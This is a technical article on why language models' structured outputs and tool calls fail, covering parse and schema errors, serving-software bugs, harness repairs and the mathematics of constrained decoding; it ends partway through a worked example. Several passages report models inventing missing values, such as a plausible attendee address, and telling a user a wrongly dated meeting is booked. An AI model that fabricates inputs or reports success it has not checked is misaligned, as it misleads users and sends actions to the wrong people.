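# Structured output failures in language models: an AI safety problem or a software quality problem?

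## What structured output is and the ways it fails

Structured output is text that a language model writes for a program to read. It must follow a set format, usually JSON, so that the program can pick out the parts it needs and act on them. Companies use it to pull figures from invoices and to turn documents into database entries. AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions, use it whenever they read a file, send an email or run a command. Often no person looks at the text before the program acts on it.

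People disagree about whether structured output failures are an AI safety problem or a software quality problem. Some see them as a safety problem because programs carry out what the model wrote, and the results can do damage. Others see them as ordinary software defects that engineers should handle like any other bug. Part of the dispute is over how to use the words "reliability" and "safety". Reliability means that a component does what its specification requires, while safety means that the system as a whole avoids losses. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, counts destroyed property and failed missions as losses, as well as deaths and injuries. Leveson also notes that serious accidents have happened while every component was working exactly as specified, so a system can be unsafe even when all its components are reliable.

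### From tokens to tool calls

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Nothing in this procedure checks the finished text as a whole. Suppose a model has just written `"duration": ` and needs a number of minutes. It may give most of the probability to `30` and a little to a quotation mark, which would open `"30 minutes"`. A human reader would accept either, but a program that needs a number would reject the second, and over enough runs the less likely token will come up.

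JSON represents data as pairs of names and values inside braces. A parser is a program that turns this text back into data, and one missing quotation mark causes an error. A schema adds rules about which fields must be present, what type each has and which values it may take.

Take an assistant that can add events to a calendar. Its developer describes the calendar tool to the model like this:

```json
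{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Add an event and email an invitation to the attendee",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":    {"type": "string"},
      "date":     {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "duration": {"type": "integer", "description": "Minutes"},
      "attendee": {"type": "string", "format": "email"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "date", "duration", "attendee"],
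    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

On Monday 7 December 2026 a user asks for a 30-minute budget review with Dana on Thursday, and the prompt includes Dana's address. The right response is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments:

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "input": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-12-10",
           "duration": 30, "attendee": "dana@example.com"}}
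```

The tool call is still only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The software around the model, the harness, parses the call, runs the calendar function and adds the result, perhaps "Event created, invitation sent", to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt. It may call another tool or end the loop by writing a closing message to the user.

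Real agents repeat this loop many times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can make hundreds of tool calls in answering a single message, and that each call and its result stay in the prompt for later steps. In the tool definitions that Bolin prints, strict schema enforcement is off, even for the tool that runs shell commands on the user's computer, so the harness has to catch bad calls.

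### Failures that a parser rejects

In a loud failure, the parser or the schema check rejects the output, the harness gets an error, and no event appears in the calendar. In a silent failure, the output passes every check and the software acts on it. Much of the evidence on whether structured output failures do harm depends on whether they are loud or silent.

The simplest loud failure is text that does not parse:

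```text
Sure! Here is the event: {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-12-10", ...
```

A strict parser fails if any text comes before the JSON, even when a person could easily find the JSON. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) measured how often output fails validation when developers enforce the schema only by stating it in the prompt. Across nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed. In 681 of those, the model had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, the row of three backticks that sets off code in a document. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 640 of the 681, so the total needs to be interpreted with care. Failure rates for the nine models ranged from 3.5% to 66.1%.

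A schema violation gets past the parser and fails at the next check:

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "input": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-12-10", "duration": "thirty"}}
```

Here the duration is a word and the attendee is missing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* warns of the same two errors and gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 and receives "two". The violations Verma recorded were often smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. A GPT-5.6 model was asked for an identifier beginning with a letter and turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`. In most of its failures, GPT-4o returned the schema itself instead of the data.

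The model may also call a tool that does not exist:

```json
{"name": "add_calendar_event",
 "input": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-12-10",
           "duration": 30, "attendee": "dana@example.com"}}
```

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups this with missing parameters and wrong types, since in each case the call does not comply with the tool's specification. These are usually called malformed tool calls, a category that also includes calls that do not parse at all. The intention behind such a call can be sound. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) merged a set of tools into one and found that 66% of the calls from a small model, Qwen3-4B, were still rejected, typically because the model had used an original tool's name. Running the rejected calls as the actions they evidently stood for raised the success rate of a larger model in the same family by 69 percentage points.

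Truncation happens when the model reaches the limit on how many tokens it may write:

```text
{"name": "create_event", "input": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-12-10", "dura
```

The response includes the reason it stopped, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to retry an incomplete tool call with a higher token limit.

The last of the loud failures is a refusal where the program expected data. Suppose the user wants to send a tenth invitation to someone who has asked for no further contact:

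```text
I can't help with sending more invitations to this person.
```

A refusal may be exactly what the model's developer wanted, but the program still doesn't get a calendar event. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists refusals and truncation as cases in which a response may not match the schema, even when the company's servers enforce it by blocking tokens that would break the format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* notes that a refusal arrives with status code 200, the web's ordinary signal for success, and that a separate field marks it as a refusal. A harness that doesn't check that field before parsing will detect only broken JSON, and may retry a request that the model has declined.

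Failures that produce an error are often easy to repair, because the harness can send the error back to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the harness returns a message naming a missing parameter. The model then tries again with the parameter filled in, and usually retries two or three times before it gives up and apologizes to the user. Verma allowed three retries at each step, and 948 of 973 runs finished.

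Of the 25 runs that did not finish, 24 came from Claude Haiku 4.5. In each of these, the first attempt had a code fence around it and a field over its length limit. The parser stopped at the fence, so the error message did not include the length violation. The model received that error only after it had removed the fence, with one or two retries left, and it never got the field under the limit. In 52% of all fenced outputs, the fence hid another violation, so a log that records only the first error will undercount the others.

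### Failures that a parser accepts

Format drift, a departure from a format the model had been following, can fall on either side of the line. Say the assistant has written dates as `2026-12-10` all morning, and then produces this:

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "input": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "10/12/2026",
           "duration": 30, "attendee": "dana@example.com"}}
```

A harness that checks the date format will reject the call. But many schemas, including the one for calendar events in OpenAI's guide, require only a string, so the call passes. A program built for American dates would then read the date as 12 October.

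Drift can also come from a change of model. Verma saw no code fences in 502 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they made up 41 of Claude Sonnet 5's 67 failures. The two models ran under different sampling settings, which may explain part of the change. Still, a working program with a strict parser could have started failing when its developer switched to the newer model. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* documents a smaller change in how newer models escape some characters in JSON. The parsed data are the same, but a program that compares the raw text stops finding matches.

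The purest silent failure is the valid-but-wrong call:

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "input": {"title": "Budget review", "date": "2026-12-17",
           "duration": 30, "attendee": "dana@example.com"}}
```

Every field is present and has the right type, but the date is a Thursday one week too late. Dana receives the invitation, the calendar function reports success, and the model tells the user that the meeting is booked. A tool can also return data to the model that are valid but wrong. *RITE* (2026) tests shopping agents on such data and calls an error silent when the data fit the schema but are wrong and no exception occurs.

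Models often put wrong values in records that satisfy the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a checked answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time but got 82.5% of the values exactly right. The best model on text scored 83.0%, and no model scored above 23.7% on meeting transcripts. One reply gave a product's target market as "25 to 35" when the people in the meeting had agreed on 15 to 35 years.

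These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", and it marks down correct items listed in a different order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scores 0.887 on text. The tests also ran in spring 2026, with the models' reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it, so current systems may well do better. Even so, the schema check was almost no help in telling whether GPT-5.4 had the content right.

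A gap in the user's request can cause a loud failure or a silent one. If the prompt has no address for Dana, the model may leave the attendee out, in which case the schema check fails and somebody finds out. Or it may make up a plausible address, and the invitation goes to a stranger. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which models tended to invent missing parameter values when they should have asked for them. Marking the field as required doesn't prevent this, because the check only confirms that an address is there. The synthesis also reproduces a list of seven common tool-use errors from an earlier benchmark, ToolScan. Some of these, such as invented function names and wrong argument types, are loud, while wrong argument values and repeated calls are often silent. Here, a repeated call would send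 Dana two invitations.

Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on what the harness checks. A duration of 3,000 minutes is a valid integer, and Anthropic's enforced mode does not support numerical limits, so a developer who wants a maximum has to test for it separately. Some failures leave no trace in the output. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents extract figures from technical datasheets. A Qwen model was passing with correct values and well-formed answers, but it had not made a single tool call. A setting meant to guarantee the answer's format had blocked the token that begins a call, so the model had never opened the datasheets. The benchmark's developers discovered this only from the record of tool calls.

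## How malformed tool calls and format drift arise and spread through agents

A setting in the serving software kept the Qwen model from opening its datasheets, and the model itself may have been able to make the calls. Malformed calls can also come from a model's tendencies or from something odd earlier in the conversation. Whether they do harm depends largely on the harness, which can report the error, prompt the model to try again, or replace the faulty part with a guess.

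### Tools unlike those in training

Models learn to call tools from examples, and they can carry the names and layouts in those examples over to tools that work differently. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* measures this effect by changing only the tool definitions. Its test environment has 168 operations, such as setting a thermostat or adding a calendar event, and 2,748 user requests. The researchers rewrote the definitions in 31 ways that all permit the same actions. One version merged all the heating tools into a single tool with an `operation` field. Another required the model to open a transaction, write each value separately and then commit.

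A run succeeds only if the actions carried out match the correct ones exactly. If a call breaks the schema, the environment rejects it and returns an error, so the model can try again. Nine open-weight models ran on all 32 versions, and two closed models ran on 13.

Success ranged from zero to 97% depending only on how the tools were presented. The small model Qwen3-4B completed 77% of tasks with the original tools, 36% with merged tools, 28% with transactions, and 7% when it had to look up each tool's arguments before calling it. Splitting tools into narrower ones or reordering arguments lowered success only slightly. The newer Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points when the merged tool took a flat list of arguments, but fell from about 83% to between 20% and 25% when it took them in one nested object. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, also uses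 this nested layout. Success rates for the closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points across the tool versions they were tested on.

Some of these failures were only in the form of the call, as when models kept calling the original tools by name after the researchers had merged them. Executing such calls as intended helped Qwen3-30B-A3B most, raising its success by 69 points. Qwen3-4B gained 38 points, and the two Qwen2.5 models gained less: 15 points for the 14B version and 24 for the 7B version. The Qwen3.5 models never gained more than 2 points on any version of the tools, so almost all their remaining errors were about what to do, not how to write the call. Executing malformed calls sometimes lowered success. With one version of the tools, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points better when the environment rejected its bad calls, probably because it could reconsider after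 seeing the error.

A developer could easily miss these problems in testing. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction procedure in 97% of single-instruction trials but completed only 28% of the tasks that needed it. Training raised success with merged tools, one of the tool versions it included, by 43 points. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, the same training raised scores by 3 points on versions it had covered and 0.3 points on the rest.

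### Templates, parsers and providers

A model receives its instructions, tool definitions and conversation as one string. The serving software builds this string with a chat template, which adds markers showing where each message begins. A parser then searches the model's reply for tool calls. If the template or the parser doesn't match the format used in training, a capable model can appear unable to call tools.

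vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one such case from start to finish. vLLM is an open-source program for serving models, and an engineer was using it to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced about 1,300 valid tool calls. vLLM produced 218.

The engineer found three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn. As a security measure, it passed a template only those options that the template's code declared openly, and Kimi's code did not declare this one. The prompt stopped after the user's message, so the model carried on in plain text.
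- Some earlier messages in the conversation had no text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser expected call identifiers like `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and vLLM threw away a call that was otherwise valid. The model had probably copied the short form from earlier calls in the conversation that another system had written.

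None of this required changing the model's parameters. After Moonshot corrected the template, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. Some of the 318 invalid calls were to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this error by blocking the tokens that would name an unavailable tool.

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models on a task that required tools, and every open-weight model called them in every session. When the researchers also turned on a schema for the final answer, the same models made no valid tool calls. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the comparison, kept calling its tools.

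Differences between providers can be large. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to companies and programs that serve its models, and measures what share of the resulting tool calls satisfy the schema. These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Provider or program | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
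| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A provider's result for one model is a poor guide to its result for another. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with the first model and 271 with the second. A service can also have a perfect schema score and still not work as intended. Groq's tool calls with Kimi K2 0905 all satisfied the schema, but its decisions about when to call a tool scored only 69.5% for agreement with Moonshot's, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome because it sells access to these models and uses its own service as the standard. However, it has published the test program and half of the requests, which lets others check the results.

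More recent figures also point to the serving software. OpenRouter is a company that passes requests on to many providers and checks the tool calls that come back. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that when OpenRouter began sending traffic away from the worst-performing providers in March 2026, the error rate fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Only the choice of provider had changed, so most of the GLM errors must have come from how some providers were running the models. Oliva usually traced the errors to parsers. He found no measurable effect from quantization alone, which many people blame and which means storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory.

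NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) separates model errors from errors in the serving software. In June 2026, Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 test requests on NVIDIA's software, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to the software. With a later version of the software, the model failed two. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed none of 46 requests with either version. GPT-OSS 120B failed 14 of 48 with each version, and 12 of those failures had causes other than the software, such as the model making one call when the request needed several. The tests include deliberately awkward cases, so these are not everyday failure rates.

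Providers also differ in how they report errors. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, list wrong status codes, empty error messages and changing field names among the ways a supposedly compatible service can fail. An empty error message is a particular problem for an agent, since it contains nothing the model can use to correct its call.

### Long sessions and model updates

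Earlier calls stay in the prompt, so the model can copy their form, as with the Kimi identifiers. When *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* ran tests on existing benchmarks, it had to keep the original tool names out of the conversation history, because models repeated them on the next turn even though those tools no longer existed.

Session length has a less uniform effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models at different points in long coding sessions. When asked to answer in a fixed text format without tools, some models broke the format or wrote much longer answers. But when models had to continue calling tools, the long history made the arguments more accurate, probably because it contained the files and tool definitions they needed. That gain was statistically clear for only one of three models once the researchers counted missing and unparseable calls as wrong. The formatting damage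 appeared mainly in older models, and newer ones often scored close to the maximum on strict formats.

Agents complete fewer tasks as sessions grow longer. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but under 10% when the same tasks were placed within a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Another 2025 study found coding agents repeating tool calls that had already failed. So a long session can produce many bad calls even when the model can still format them correctly.

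A model update can change how a model formats its output, as with the code fences that Verma found in Claude Sonnet 5. It also requires new serving code. Oliva reports that providers differ most in the week after a release, when programs such as vLLM are still being updated for the model's template and call format. Moonshot prepared code for Kimi K2 before its release, but getting it right still took weeks. These problems may be one reason developers are slow to switch to new versions. Li and colleagues found older versions of open models still in use after newer ones came out, and suggest that a version that has passed a developer's own tests becomes a safe default.

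### What the error categories count

A schema check can catch four of the seven ToolScan errors that Albayaydh and colleagues list: invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. It will usually miss the other three, which are wrong argument values, repeated calls and too few calls. A total across all seven therefore mixes errors that stop a program with errors it acts on.

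Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied where wrong arguments come from. They sorted them into five types:

- missing information
- extra conditions that the user never asked for
- invented parameter names
- values that depart from the task
- values that break the tool's documented type or format

They then took 600 reference runs for each of four models and altered the input in 15 ways, which gave 9,000 altered runs per model. Six of the changes were to the tool's documentation, four to the user's request, and five to the data that tools returned.

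Stating the wrong data type in the documentation caused the most badly formatted values. With GPT-4o-mini, they appeared in 24% of runs, compared with 2% to 4.5% for the other changes to the documentation. Removing one detail from the user's request led to off-task values in about half of that model's runs, often because the model made up the missing detail. Corrupting a tool's JSON output also raised the rate of badly formatted arguments to 7.3% in the next call, so one program's malformed output can cause another's. Invented parameter names stayed below 4% for every model under every change, and the researchers conclude that these come mainly from the model itself.

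A good part of the off-task rates is probably ordinary variation between runs, because GPT-4o-mini produced off-task values in 20% of its runs even when only the style of field names in the returned data changed. The four models were already old when the study came out, so current ones should make fewer of these errors. More than half of the failed runs contained several types of error.

A malformed call may also result from an earlier mistake. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labeled every step of 2,620 long runs by models including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error. For example, an agent that has misread a list of files may then ask for one that doesn't exist. Correcting the form of that request would leave the misreading in place. *Diagnosing with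 Insights* notes that strong agents often correct their own mistakes, so an early one need not ruin the run.

Stronger models may also fail by omitting a tool call, which leaves nothing to validate. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), missing calls made up 55% to 57% of failures for GPT-5.2 Pro and 36% to 40% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, which more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call.

### What the harness does with a bad call

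Suppose the assistant from the calendar example sends `"duration": "thirty"` where the tool needs a number. The harness has several options:

| Response | Result | Does an error appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the call and stop | No event | Yes |
| Return the error and let the model retry | Usually a correct event | Yes, in the log |
| Repair the value to `30` | A correct event | Only if the harness logs the repair |
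| Fill in a default of 60 minutes | An event twice as long as it should be | No |
| Drop the field | An event of whatever length the calendar uses by default | No |

Repair is safe when the output has only one possible reading. Removing a code fence leaves the data unchanged, but keeping only the first whole number in a field measured in minutes would turn "1.5 hours" into one minute. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) describes a typical sequence of repairs in a system where a model proposes constraints to a program that solves logic problems. If the response doesn't parse, the software removes the model's reasoning, looks inside code fences, fixes stray commas and quotation marks, and finally keeps the longest piece that parses. If that fails too, it treats the response as empty. It also discards any proposal that fails a later check. That system can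 still use a shortened list of proposals, but the same repairs to a truncated guest list would produce a valid list with some guests missing.

Software hides a failure most completely when it replaces the missing answer with a default. In the code behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), where agents play a game by choosing colours, the software retries up to ten times and then enters "GREEN" as the agent's choice. A note in the reasoning field records the error, but a program that only counts choices would treat the default as a real one. The paper reports that this never happened with its main model. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), another study of agents playing games, handles failures more openly. Its software retries once without ever inferring a move from words in the reply, and if the retry fails, it marks the round as a parsing failure and leaves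 it out of the results.

A service can also ignore a field after the call leaves the harness. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of a query to a commercial search service that filters by job level and company size. The service returned 28,417 results when the size range was written as `51,200`. It returned 160,884 when the range was written as `51-200`, exactly as many as when the range was left out, so it had evidently ignored the range. Writing `vice_president` where the service expected `vp` gave no results. All four replies had a success status code and reported no error. Services often explain the accepted spellings only in prose, so a schema check on the agent's side would pass every version.

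Models rarely catch silent failures on their own. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on silent failures in 15 real services, and unprotected agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. With a warning attached to the suspect result, the rate was still 70.1%. It fell to 18.2% when a short prompt also told the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined". The agents had assumed that they were expected to answer with a number. When the harness handled failed results itself, the outcome depended much less on the model.

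Dropping a bad call without returning an error may hurt the performance of even good models. On the benchmark tasks in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, the software dropped invalid calls and gave the model no chance to retry. Merging the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by between 16 and 67 points on these tasks, compared with one point in the main environment, which returned errors to the model. The tasks also differed, so the missing error messages may explain only part of the gap.

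### How failures add up over a run

Small failure rates matter because agents make many calls. If each call has a 1% chance of being malformed, and the failures are independent, the chance that a run of 50 calls contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

For 300 calls, which is within the range that Bolin reports for Codex, it is 95%.

Retries greatly reduce this risk if attempts fail independently. At a 1% failure rate per attempt, a call with two retries fails all three attempts one time in a million (0.01³). Over 50 calls, the chance of at least one unrecovered failure is then about 0.005%. But if the same failure repeats every time, the chance stays at 39.5%. Real systems are in between. If one failure in ten always repeats, about 4.9% of runs still contain a call that never succeeds.

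Repeated failures are common when the cause persists, such as a parser that rejects a valid identifier or a tool description that gives the wrong type. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) reports that one model, RNJ-1, averaged 9.5 failed tool calls and 12 identical repeated calls per run that ended with a wrong answer. Clustered failures like these affect fewer runs than the formula predicts, but those runs are much harder to recover.

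A 1% error rate is realistic for some open models in 2026. OpenRouter measured roughly that for GLM-5 after rerouting. Its *Auto Exacto* documentation defines the rate as the share of requests ending in tool calls where at least one call has invalid JSON, a missing or unknown name, or arguments that break the schema. This excludes requests where the model should have called a tool but didn't. By a similar measure, vLLM's first test of Kimi K2 would have had an error rate of 12% (30 bad calls out of 248), which leaves out about a thousand expected calls that never appeared.

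For closed models, the available rates per call are older. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 0.01% of GPT-5's tool calls were invalid on travel-planning tasks, against 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4o and 32.5% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Qwen3-8B had a rate of 0.7%. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) has newer figures, but for final answers, on a task where agents had to find a particular GitHub page. With up to ten tool calls allowed, 0.2% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro were malformed, as were 2.2% of those from Grok 4.1 Fast. The same models gave the address of a real but wrong page in 26% to 39% of runs.

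*Toward Agentic SysAdmin* found a similar imbalance across 24,000 runs on system administration tasks: 43% produced valid output with wrong values, and 8% produced invalid output. Retries can do little about the wrong values, because a value that fits the schema raises no error and so doesn't trigger a retry. If 1% of calls contain such a value, 39.5% of 50-call runs will contain at least one, however many retries the developer allows.

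## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format before the software picks one, so the finished output parses and fits the schema. A harness that rejects a malformed call and asks for another acts only after the model has made the mistake. However, blocking tokens changes how likely each remaining output is, and it can replace errors that a parser would have caught with wrong answers that pass every check.

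### The masking procedure

Constrained decoding leaves the model itself alone and works on the probabilities that the model produces at each step:

1. Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the schema into rules that a program can follow one character at a time.
2. While the model writes, the software keeps track of its position in those rules, such as "inside the value of `duration`, after one digit".
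3. From that position, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This step is called masking.
4. The remaining probabilities now add up to less than 1, so the software divides each of them by their sum.
5. It samples a token, updates its position and goes back to step 3.

Suppose the assistant from the calendar example has just written `"duration": `, and the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

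| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `30` | 0.90 | Yes | 0.957 |
| `"` | 0.06 | No | 0 |
| `45` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.043 |

The text "thirty" is now impossible, because the model would have to open a quotation mark to write it.

The markers that end the output and begin a tool call are also tokens, so the mask can block them. Blocking the end marker keeps the model from stopping before the last brace. But if the rules describe only the final answer, the mask also blocks tool calls, which is why the Qwen model answered without opening its datasheets. Anthropic avoids this conflict by applying an answer's schema only to the answer, not to tool calls or the model's reasoning.

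*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early paper on the method, points out that it works with any way of picking tokens, as long as the software has access to the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide the full set at the time, so their customers could not apply their own mask.

### Automata, grammars and token boundaries

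The simplest set of rules is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads characters. One state might mean that the next character must be the first digit of the duration, and another that at least one digit has been read. The calendar call has four fields with no nesting, so a finite automaton can describe it completely.

A comment thread is harder, because each reply can have replies of its own. The program must track how many brackets are still open, and with a fixed number of states it can count only up to a fixed limit. A context-free grammar solves this with rules that refer to themselves, such as "a comment is a text followed by a list of comments". The program that follows such a grammar is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. It adds an entry to the stack when a nested comment begins and removes it when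 the comment ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives recursive structures as the reason for using context-free grammars, with the example of a web page whose components contain other components. Engines may still limit the depth of nesting. The one that Asadulaev (2026) describes in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* has a stack that holds up to 64 entries.

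Tokens complicate both approaches because their boundaries don't always match JSON's. The two characters `"}` often form a single token, which closes a string and an object at once. This token is legal after Dana's address, the last field in the call, but not after the title, because the date is still missing. A quotation mark alone would be legal there. The software therefore has to check every character of a token, in order, against the rules before allowing it.

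A token can also be smaller than the units of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar with operators named `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. A model may write `b` and `v` as separate tokens, and a parser that processes only whole words doesn't advance after either one. Engines handle this with a lexer, which tracks progress within a word. After `bv`, the lexer has narrowed the possibilities to these three operators.

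### Keeping the mask fast

Qwen3.5, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, and the software has to allow or block each of them at every step. A small model on a laptop takes about 7 to 15 milliseconds per step, so doing this slowly could easily double the waiting time.

Outlines, an open-source library from 2023, computes and stores the allowed tokens for each state of the automaton in advance, so during generation it only has to look up the current state. The drawback is that storing them can take a lot of memory. Asadulaev calculates that a plain table of this kind for Qwen3.5 takes 77 MB for a schema with 104 states and 1.5 GB for one with 1,970.

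A stack makes the table harder to prepare, since there is no limit to what the stack might contain. *XGrammar* (2024) describes an engine, which vLLM can use, that checks most tokens in advance and stores the results, because the validity of those tokens depends only on the top of the stack. It checks the few remaining tokens, such as one that closes an object and then the list around it, against the full stack during generation. Some grammars also allow several readings of the same text, which can make the number of states grow exponentially. XGrammar's successor, *XGrammar-2* (2026), combines the stored results with Earley parsing, an older algorithm that follows all the readings together. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reduces preparation time by analyzing the grammar and the vocabulary together to skip combinations that no token could produce.

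Asadulaev's engine stores no table and recomputes the mask on the graphics processor at each step, which takes 7 to 18 microseconds. It also skips the model wherever the schema allows only one continuation. After a person's name, for example, the only legal text may be `, "age":`, which the engine can write directly. In a test on six data extraction tasks, the engine wrote 31% of the tokens this way, and the model ran 226 times instead of 343, so enforced output can take less computation to generate than free text.

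OpenAI reported in 2024 that compiling a typical schema took less than ten seconds on its first use, and a complex one up to a minute. Anthropic now stops compiling after 180 seconds and keeps a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use.

### OpenAI's launch figures

OpenAI began enforcing schemas in August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode ensured valid JSON but didn't enforce particular fields. In OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, GPT-4 from June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time, while a new version of GPT-4o with enforcement matched it 100% of the time.

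Most of this improvement came from the new GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI had also trained to follow schemas. It scored 93% without enforcement, so masking added only the last seven points. Those points matter to developers, because at 93% about one response in fourteen fails. Masking is still useful in 2026, since the newer models Verma tested still broke the format when the schema was only in the prompt. But the 100% score covers only the format, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that values could still be wrong.

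### What masking does to probabilities

Let p(s) be the probability that the model, without a mask, writes the string s. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At step t, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Step 4 of the procedure divides the chosen token's probability by Zₜ. For a valid string of n tokens, the probability with masking is therefore

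q(s) = p(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

For an invalid string it is zero. Every Zₜ is at most 1, so their product is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make p(s) smaller:

q(s) ≥ p(s) for every valid string s.

The two are equal only if the mask never removes a token with any probability along the way to s.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to argue that masking does not make a model less accurate. If the correct answer satisfies the schema, masking can only make that answer more likely. The proof compares two runs with the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, so it doesn't cover any harm caused by asking for JSON. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which is reasonable if a program has to read the output.

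The schema must also allow the correct answer. If the calendar schema permitted only durations of 30 or 60 minutes, a user who asked for 45 would always get the wrong duration.

The inequality holds for plain sampling, where the software picks tokens according to their probabilities. Many systems first drop the least likely tokens, which can break the inequality. Suppose two valid tokens have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.06, an invalid one has 0.05, and the software keeps the likeliest tokens until they cover 90%. Without a mask, it keeps both valid tokens. With a mask, the first token's share rises to 0.937, which already exceeds 90%, so the software drops the second.

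Another common method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an approximate way to find the most probable output. If the greedy output is already valid, masking leaves it unchanged, because each of its tokens is still the most probable one allowed. If it is invalid, masking produces a different string, which may or may not be correct.

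Nothing in the inequality depends on s being correct. It applies to every valid string, including the wrong ones.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 or C with 0.2. The schema allows only the strings "Ax" and "By", and "By" is the correct answer. The model writes x after A with probability 0.1 and y after B with probability 0.9.

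Without a mask, the probability of "By" is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and that of "Ax" is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The schema check rejects the other 68% of outputs.

With a mask, the software blocks C, so the allowed first tokens have a total probability of 0.8. A rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. After A the only legal token is x, and after B it is y, so the second step is no longer a choice. The formula gives the same results:

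- q("Ax") = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.625
- q("By") = 0.27 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.375

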